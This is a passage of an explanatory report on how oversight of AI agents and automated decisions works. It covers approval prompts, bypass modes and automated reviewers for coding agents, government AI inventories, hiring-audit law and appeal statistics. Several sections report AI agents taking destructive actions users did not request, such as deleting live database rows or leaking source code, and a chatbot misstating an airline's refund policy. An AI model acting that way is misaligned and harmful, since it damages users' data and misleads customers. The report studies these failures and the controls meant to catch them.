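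Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate shows that many users click approve by reflex. That is probably true, given Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, since most of the proposed actions may be harmless.

The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan gives the user more to object to. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any single step. They would then object to at least one step in 39% of plans with 16 independent steps (1 − 0.97^16), even if they read plans no more carefully than prompts. Asking the user to approve a plan is still a good use of their time, because one decision covers many steps and comes before any damage. But the agent can depart from an approved plan, so its individual actions still need limits or an automated reviewer.

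By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a standing rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of all users with a very broad rule could be about 48% or about 24%.

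Another figure, 62%, combines two quite different choices by counting everyone who has ever used bypass mode, which skips the prompts entirely, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The clearest figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode. Some of these sessions may run in a sandbox, where skipping prompts is reasonable, and a few heavy users may account for many of them. Even so, a company that lists human approval among its controls should check its employees' settings as well as its policy.

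### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as summarised by jc-aiwiki, reports that full automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%.

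Anthropic points out that Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so part of the rise may reflect people changing the settings to suit them. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

Interrupting works well when an agent heads in the wrong direction for several minutes, but it can't stop a deletion that takes half a second. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching, and few people watch a screen for as long as the longest stretches of work last. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

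Some of Anthropic's customers have described their own practice. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed staff at three companies that use the automated reviewer:

- At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright. One of them runs three or four sessions at once but checks every code review the agent writes for colleagues before it goes out.
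- At Gusto, a software company, an engineer goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure.
- At Garner Health, a manager set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people.

These employees reserve their attention for actions that are hard to reverse or affect others, much as Singapore's framework recommends. However, they are satisfied customers featured in the supplier's article, so their habits may not be typical.

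Gusto also found that roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included a block by the reviewer. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the blocks could be false. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, which gives a session with 26 actions about a 10% chance of at least one false block. To tell whether the reviewer is useful, Gusto would have to check whether the blocked actions were harmful.

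### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the results of the two kinds of approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database counted as 7 for severity, and leaking a company's entire source code as 10.

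Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer contained harm of severity level 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate was also lower with the automated reviewer at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Serious harm was 60% lower with the reviewer on, but this difference doesn't reliably measure the reviewer's effect, because users chose their own mode, probably based on the task. The Gusto engineer, for example, approves actions by hand on live infrastructure, as Anthropic advises everyone to do, which puts his most dangerous sessions in the manual group. That group could have more serious harm even if people and the reviewer were equally good at stopping it. The bias could also run the other way if people use the reviewer for longer tasks, which offer more chances for something to go wrong.

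The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions get flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 63 contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contain serious harm. If they flag 2,625 sessions with the automated reviewer, perhaps because blocked actions look suspicious, the share is 2.4%. These percentages match Anthropic's, even though the two modes are equally safe in this example. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the share flagged in each mode.

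The grading model may also tend to misclassify something the user said as consent, as the reviewer does. It would then record the harm as requested by the user and leave it out of the 2.4%.

A fairer comparison would randomly assign new users to a mode and count serious harm per 1,000 sessions, whether flagged or not, with people checking a sample of the grades. Anthropic's staged release made a weaker comparison possible, between the change in harm among customers who got the reviewer by default and the change among those for whom it was still optional. Until someone publishes either comparison, the controlled trial is better evidence that the reviewer catches more than people do, and the session data are only consistent with that finding.

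### What developers disclose about their agents

Most developers publish far less than this. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public sources up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

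Some developers test the underlying model but not the agent built on it, so their tests leave out the agent's tools and permissions. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Only four of them had safety evaluations of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Staufer and colleagues also recorded the controls that developers describe:

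| Control | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |

Companies that sell tools for building business agents often leave the controls to the customer. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, actions require approval by default, but an agent triggered automatically by a data change can run without approval. A shop that built its refund agent this way might believe it had an approval step when the automatic version had none.

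The researchers didn't test the agents, and they distinguish "none found" from a confirmed absence because a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing. However, they gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers sent substantive comments. A buyer who finds no test results should ask for them before letting the agent handle money or accounts.

### Safeguards in the federal inventory

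US agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 41 agencies, including 445 high-impact uses. Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact uses, Justice 114 and Homeland Security 55. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from the government's own data file, counts what agencies reported about each safeguard for the 445 uses:

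| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Human fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

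A blank field in the last column means the agency gave no answer, and AI Analytics never counts it as a "no", so the column doesn't show that 317 systems lack an appeal process. Many of the 445 systems weren't in use yet, so the duties didn't apply to them. At Veterans Affairs, only 90 high-impact uses were deployed in April 2026. The data file also seems to predate some corrections, since it still lists two high-impact uses at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which relabelled one of them in April.

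The compliance record isn't much better when only systems in use are counted. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

Appeals lag behind testing even when blank answers are excluded. Agencies had established an appeal process for 16 of the 128 uses with an answer (12.5%), compared with 45 of 127 (35%) for testing. The gap may exist because a technical team can run tests by itself, while an appeal needs staff with the authority to change decisions.

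A completed inventory field is only the agency's own claim. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished and the monitoring plan was in progress.

### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April deadline for applying the safeguards, and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had met every requirement and had paused or ended any use that fell short. Its updated inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. Veterans Affairs completed the fields for its 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The State Department had two remaining high-impact uses, and neither inventory entry included information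 about appeals.

Other agencies were late. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use hadn't met all the requirements, and the agency said it was still confirming the status of its systems. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not posted an update or replied. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said this was no excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

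Homeland Security finally posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found most of the safeguard fields filled in, along with some odd changes. Without giving a reason, Immigration and Customs Enforcement had moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". Because of the exemption for pilots, changing a tool's status can remove a duty while staff keep using the tool.

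Some changes in the update also appear to be honest corrections. The same agency disclosed that a translation tool, previously listed as not yet deployed, had been in use since June 2025. It also retired a tool that scored how likely non-citizens were to abscond. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified one screening tool as high-impact, although it marked an appeal process as not applicable.

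Agencies rarely waived the requirements for high-impact AI. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 compliance plans, most of which described a waiver process, but no agency said it had approved a waiver. By April 2026, the Energy Department had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it classified the tool as not high-impact, so the requirement shouldn't have applied.

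The lack of waivers doesn't prove that agencies met the requirements. Deciding that a system isn't high-impact takes less paperwork than a waiver and removes all of those requirements at once.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026), an advocacy group, reviewed the first year under the memorandum and found "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". It named reduced resources and unclear requirements among the causes. CDT added that inconsistent reporting and unclear risk classifications make it hard to assess the effects of the AI systems.

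### How agencies explain a lower label

Relabelling is easiest to measure between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, because Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. After the rules changed, 175 of the matched uses previously labelled "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" became high-impact and 32 did not. The 32 include nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them a tool that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. Eight matched uses with neither earlier label also became high-impact.

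For more than half of the downgrades, agencies reasoned that the AI's output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Across the whole inventory, agencies placed 110 uses in a category for systems that are presumed to be high-impact but that the agency judged not to be.

The Department of Health and Human Services classified two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that none of the four uses with the earlier labels kept a high-risk label. One of the four extracts details about the parents of separated children from government notices. The department said this system is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and that its output isn't a principal basis for decisions.

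That explanation is reasonable if staff read each notice themselves. If they rely on the extracted details and the system omits a parent's name, the error could delay a reunion even though the AI made no decision. A related tool handles reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In 2024, the department said the tool would recommend which reports to handle first. A similar entry for 2025 doesn't mention priorities. The public inventory doesn't show whether the tool changed or only its description did.

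Other explanations are more convincing. NASA, with one high-impact use out of 425, said most of its AI is still in research because human spaceflight has strict safety standards. The Energy Department relabelled two general Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and did not reply to questions, but an office assistant would rarely be the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

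Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading a mobile identity tool for travellers, and it deleted the safeguard information it had published. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover more tools that are harmless, but an agency couldn't avoid it by adding a final sign-off. A simpler improvement would be to require agencies to publish a reason for every downgrade and keep the old safeguard entries visible.

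### New York City's law on hiring tools

Private employers in New York City similarly have to decide how to classify their tools. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and gender bias every year, to publish the results, and to notify applicants. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

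Two employers can therefore use the same software on similar applicants and have different duties. *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains that a company whose managers play the predominant role can properly treat itself as exempt. The Joint Research Centre's experiment showed that people who often overrule a system can still pass on its bias, so this exemption may remove the audit and leave the bias in place.

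For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The researchers don't conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or might have sent notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

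The published audits also give an incomplete picture of bias. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had audits in the collection. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The law requires employers to report such a ratio but not to change or stop using the tool.

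Earlier research had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results may be compatible, because if each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being too low, an audit with 18 ratios would contain at least one low ratio about 52% of the time.

Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or gender. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants didn't state their gender. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would fall to 40/150 and the ratio to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others. Some auditors used no real applicants, and at least one generated the scores with a random-number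 function, so those scores didn't measure the tool.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A low ratio could help an applicant win a discrimination case, and researchers quoted in Consumer Reports' *New Research* suggest that lawyers may therefore consider it safer to ignore the law. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and the city has rarely looked for violations. State auditors called enforcement "ineffective" in an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors hadn't set out to estimate how common violations are, but the difference shows how much the results of an inspection can depend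 on who does it.

The city's oversight of its own agencies has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a later state audit that found the city relies on agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools.

New York could keep its definition but make it harder to avoid by requiring every employer that uses automated hiring software to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why the law doesn't apply, in one public register. Inspectors could then check the explanation against how managers use the scores. The state bills that Fisher Phillips describes would go further by closing the exemption and letting applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. But applicants can sue only if they find out that a tool assessed them, and few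 employers in the student survey had posted the notice disclosing this.

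## What complaint and appeal records show

People can't contest a decision they don't know about, so a complaint procedure has to start with the organisation telling them what it decided and how.

### The steps of a complaint procedure

A procedure that could have helped the customer in the first section, whose account the shop wrongly closed over three returns, has eight steps:

1. On the day of the closure, the shop writes to her that it has closed the account and that an AI agent took part in the decision.
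2. It gives the actual reason, "three returns between 3 and 9 May", which she can answer. "Suspicious activity" would leave her nothing to rebut.
3. It offers a channel that she can use without the account, such as a phone number or an open web form.
4. It acknowledges the complaint with a reference number and a date for the answer, and stops any further steps against her, such as deleting her purchase history.
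5. Someone who didn't approve the closure reviews it. That person can see what the agent saw, provided that the shop still has the record, and has the power to reopen the account.
6. The reviewer answers by the promised date. If the date passes, the account reopens until someone has looked at the case.
7. The remedy covers what she lost. The shop reopens the account, honours the warranty claim she couldn't make, and removes the fraud label from any record that other systems read.
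8. The reviewer notes the cause of the mistake. The team that runs the agent adds the case to its tests and looks for other closures with the same cause.

The laws described earlier require some of these steps in some situations, but seldom all. Companies' own procedures also vary. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells banned users of its Claude models to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. This works only because a ban doesn't block login. Anthropic promises a reply "as soon as we can", so users can't tell when an answer is overdue.

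### Why few complaints don't mean few errors

Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 60% of them understand the notice, 10% of those complain and 80% of the complaints succeed, the organisation receives 60 complaints and corrects 48 refusals, leaving 952 in place. A manager who sees only the complaints might think the system makes very few mistakes.

The table shows what happens if the organisation improves one part of the procedure and leaves the rest as it was.

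| Improvement | Complaints | Refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 |
| Reviewers uphold every justified complaint | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone understands the notice | 100 | 80 |
| 20% of those who understand it complain | 120 | 96 |

Perfect reviewers would add only 12 corrections, so a clear notice and an easy form help more here than better review. Clearer notices and easier forms also increase the number of complaints, so an organisation that rewards managers for low complaint numbers gives them a reason to write worse notices.

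People also need to know that a complaint or appeal route exists before they can use it. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* (2026), a member of Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and social media platforms, recalls that most people in the EU didn't know such bodies existed when the first ones opened in 2024. The centre received 23 cases on its first day.

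### Denials of care under Medicare Advantage

Some of the best appeal figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide US public health insurance to many older and disabled people. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval before getting certain treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the figures that insurers must report to the government. The approximate counts in the last two rows are calculated from its percentages.

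| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | – |
| Denied in full or part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed to the insurer | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Reversed in full or part | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

Appeals thus reversed about 9% of all denials. The figures don't show how many denials involved AI. Some insurers use it to review requests but don't have to report how often. A bill in Congress would make them report how many requests they approve or deny using such technology, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

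People who appeal aren't a random sample of those refused, so their results don't show that four out of five denials were wrong. If the organisation made 9,000 correct refusals as well as the 1,000 wrongful ones above, 10% of its refusals were errors. If 20 of the people correctly refused also complain, and all of them lose, the organisation reverses 48 of 80 complaints, or 60%. If 180 of them complain and lose, it reverses 48 of 240, or 20%, even though the error rate is still 10%.

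Finding the error rate requires checking a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody appealed. The US health department's Office of Inspector General did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), using 250 denials of care issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in June 2019. Coding experts checked each eligible case against Medicare's coverage rules, and doctors read the medical records where the decision depended on medical need. The office estimated that 13% of the denied requests met the rules. By contrast, insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed in 2014–2016.

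Part of the gap comes from missing documents. A doctor may send a test result only with the appeal, in which case both the first denial and the reversal are reasonable on the evidence available at the time. The periods also differ, and the earlier figure includes denied payments as well as denied care.

An error rate of 13% is still serious. Insurers denied 1.5 million requests for care in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of the denials were wrong, there were about 195,000 mistakes. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, more than half were not corrected on appeal.

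Reversal rates also vary widely by service. In June 2024, the same 19 insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for nursing facilities (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*) but only 36% for long-term hospital care (HHS Office of Inspector General, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*). The 95% rate gave the inspector general good reason to worry about the 82% of nursing-facility denials that nobody appealed. Patients who don't appeal may be too ill to do so or may have weaker cases, and the appeal figures don't show which.

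KFF collected data for 2025 from the largest insurers, which reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in federal marketplace plans. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully. If so, a high reversal rate may partly reflect good review, and a company could lower its rate by rejecting complaints carelessly.

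### Complaints against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove their posts, suspend their accounts or leave up content they reported. They complain to the platform first and can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. Over the Act's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

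Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* combines the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision, at least in part, in 39.1% of them. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. For the reasons above, the reversal rate is a poor measure of error, though Maynard calls it the closest thing to a self-graded error rate. SHEIN's rate might be high because its filter is bad, or because it restores listings once sellers send a missing certificate.

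Nobody can say with confidence how many of these decisions AI made. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the platforms' own reports with the official database where they must record each decision. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but classified none of their database entries from July to December 2025 as fully automated. X marked almost all its entries as not automated, although it had acted on the content the same day users created it.

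TikTok is the clearest case because it recorded 91% of its decisions as fully automated. It reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of use and deciding 15.4 million complaints, or about 6 for every 100 actions. It reversed its decision in 46.2% of those complaints, or about 7.1 million, equal to 2.8% of the actions.

That total provides a check on one of TikTok's claims. The company says its systems' *precision*, the share of flagged items that really break the rules, is 97.6%. This implies that 2.4% of its actions were mistakes, which is fewer than it reversed after complaints, and those reversals leave out mistakes nobody complained about. The figures may cover somewhat different decisions, since users can also complain when a platform refuses to remove something. But reversals give a rough minimum for the number of errors, and a company that claims an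 error rate below that minimum should explain why.

TikTok decided about 84,000 complaints a day. The Act forbids platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, but the totals don't show how much a person contributed to each decision. If a person just quickly clicked to approve an automated recommendation, that would raise the same doubts as the approval prompts in earlier sections.

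### When an outside body decides

Few disputes reach an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 submissions in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes with a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

Most of those defeats may have little to do with the merits of the disputes. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the process. After a user fills in a free form, staff check that the dispute is within the centre's scope, then ask the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. Otherwise, experts judge whether the platform followed its own policies.

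Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre made about 10,300 decisions, and 88% went against the platform. But 72% of all decisions were defaults, made without reviewing the content. In the roughly 2,900 cases where staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The centre got the content even less often for account suspensions. It received more than 5,000 eligible requests but got the content in fewer than 150 cases, and it disagreed with the platform in 35% of those.

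A default in the user's favour is a sensible rule, since otherwise a platform could win by not answering. But it works only if the platform acts on the decision, and the outside bodies' decisions aren't binding. The average decision from Appeals Centre Europe also took 65 days. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a similar body in Berlin. TikTok's final handling of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's did in about 13%. Some of the paper's authors work for User Rights and others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth, but the gap between the two platforms is still too large to ignore. A user can win against Meta and stay suspended, which is why the reviewer in step 5 needs the power to reverse the original decision.

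One of the centre's cases did go as the law intends. A Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech in March 2025. TikTok sent the centre the post in May, and the centre found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed the centre's recommendation to restore the post and clear the user's record.

### Banned accounts at an AI company

Anthropic publishes figures on the accounts it bans. The figures for the latest half-year come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earlier ones come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 come from the campaign site No AI Lockout, which copied them from Anthropic's page.

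| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. Its detection may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans, or one faulty rule may have caught many innocent users at once. Anthropic says its safeguards team designs "detections and monitoring", but it doesn't explain the increase or say how many bans were automatic.

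About 3.5% of banned users appealed. Many of the rest were probably spammers or people with several accounts, who would have little reason to appeal. But if 1% of the 11 million unappealed bans were wrong, 110,000 accounts were banned by mistake, more than twice the number restored. Anthropic could estimate the actual number of mistaken bans by rechecking a few thousand bans chosen at random.

### Robodebt

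Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a faulty rule can stay in place even when complaints about it succeed. Centrelink, the government's welfare service, ran the scheme at full scale from 2016 to 2019, using fixed rules rather than machine learning. Software compared the fortnightly income that people on benefits had reported with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

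Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits. Before the scheme, staff would often have asked her employer when she earned the money. Under the scheme, she would have to disprove the debt herself by finding payslips, sometimes from years earlier.

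People complained from the start. Those with payslips could often get a debt reduced or cancelled, but Centrelink corrected only that debt and kept averaging other people's incomes. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so few people heard about the ruling, and it helped only the person whose case it was.

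The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, also investigated in 2017. The report recommended clearer letters and better support but didn't settle whether the debts were lawful. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman. Government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation.

Two women finally brought the question to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. Centrelink wiped Madeleine Masterton's debt before a judge could rule on it. In November 2019 the government conceded that Deanna Amato's debt of about A$2,750 was unlawful. It stopped raising debts from averages alone and in 2020 announced refunds of about A$720 million to some 373,000 people. The changes came too late for some people, including two men whose mothers told the royal commission that their sons had taken their own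 lives after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

By 2017, Centrelink had the information it needed to find the fault. Each time payslips showed that an averaged income was wrong, staff learned that the method could produce a debt the person didn't owe. Counting these cases by cause would have shown that the method was the problem. But the procedure treated each complaint as a question about one person's income, and officials had reasons not to ask whether the method itself was at fault. Step 8 is therefore hardest to carry out when the fault lies in something that senior people want to keep. Officials would have found it harder to deflect an outside body that could see all the reversals and had to publish its findings.

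### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small claim in Canada had a wider effect because the tribunal published its reasons. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight after a grandmother's death. The site's chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The law firm Lerners explains that the chatbot's words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that ruled out such late applications, and that Moffatt didn't open it. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund on 17 November, according to Hong and Foster in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, but Air Canada refused.

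Moffatt claimed C$880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes online. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reports that the tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

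The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the case as negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customers a duty of care, it failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt relied on the answer and lost money. Having the correct information on another page of its site did not excuse the airline. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal reasoned that a consumer can't be expected to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, according to Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024).

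The decision doesn't bind courts, and it may not concern AI in today's sense. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot could have followed a script. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. If the shop's refund agent promises a customer money that the returns policy forbids, the shop would have trouble avoiding the promise by pointing to the policy page.

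The case also shows how much a complainant has to do. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the chat, exchanged emails with the airline, rejected a C$200 coupon, filed a claim and, 15 months after applying for the refund, was awarded about C$650. A customer who got the same answer but closed the window would have had little proof. The award didn't require Air Canada to find such customers.

### Who should do the work of finding errors

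When a system relies on complaints, the people it has harmed must detect, prove and report its mistakes, often while they are ill or short of money. They also lack the expertise to do this. Trujillo and colleagues note that users reporting content under the Digital Services Act often have to classify it as illegal without any legal training. Organisations don't always handle complaints properly either. KPMG's comparison of audits under the Act lists internal complaint handling among the duties that drew the most negative opinions from auditors.

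Complaints can still uncover facts that no audit would. For example, only the shop's customer knows that her three returns were faulty kettles. People with a right to complain can also challenge a decision when the organisation is unwilling to look for its own mistakes, as Centrelink was. The Robodebt refunds began with two people who refused to accept their debts. So an organisation should keep its complaint procedure but not use it as its main way of finding errors.

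Open channels also attract unfounded complaints. Maynard found that platforms suspended users 1.65 million times in half a year for repeatedly filing clearly unfounded complaints, and YouTube made 1.52 million of these suspensions. Some limit is reasonable, but a user suspended by mistake can't contest the platform's next error. Limiting the number of open complaints per person would do less damage.

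Automatic correction reduces the burden more than a better form would. Once a reviewer finds the cause of one mistake, the organisation searches for other decisions with the same cause and corrects them without waiting for complaints. In a small example from the HHS Office of Inspector General, an insurer's software picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, so the insurer refused to pay $108. When the inspectors asked for the file, the insurer found the fault and reported that it might have affected 163 other claims.

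At the shop, the reviewer might find that the agent counts exchanges of faulty goods as returns. Staff would search the logs for account closures that depended on such an exchange, check a sample to confirm the same cause, reopen the accounts and write to the customers. If half of the 1,000 wrongful refusals in the earlier example had one cause, a single successful complaint could lead to 500 corrections, compared with 48 from all the complaints together.

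Searching the records works for faults that leave a trace there, such as a wrong formula or a misread field. It is much less useful when an agent judges each case slightly too harshly, because no feature in the records separates the wrong refusals from the right ones. To find those errors, the organisation has to recheck random samples. It should apply corrections automatically only when they benefit the person. If the search shows that the shop overpaid some customers, they should get a notice and a chance to answer before it takes anything back. Robodebt went wrong by treating a calculated amount as a debt until the person disproved it, and an automatic correction against a customer could repeat that mistake.

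## What incident reports show and which logs they need

Some failures are discovered without a complaint. A database disappears, or a security team sees traffic it can't explain, and someone has to work out what an agent did. If the right records survive, investigators can also find out which control failed.

### A database deleted during a freeze

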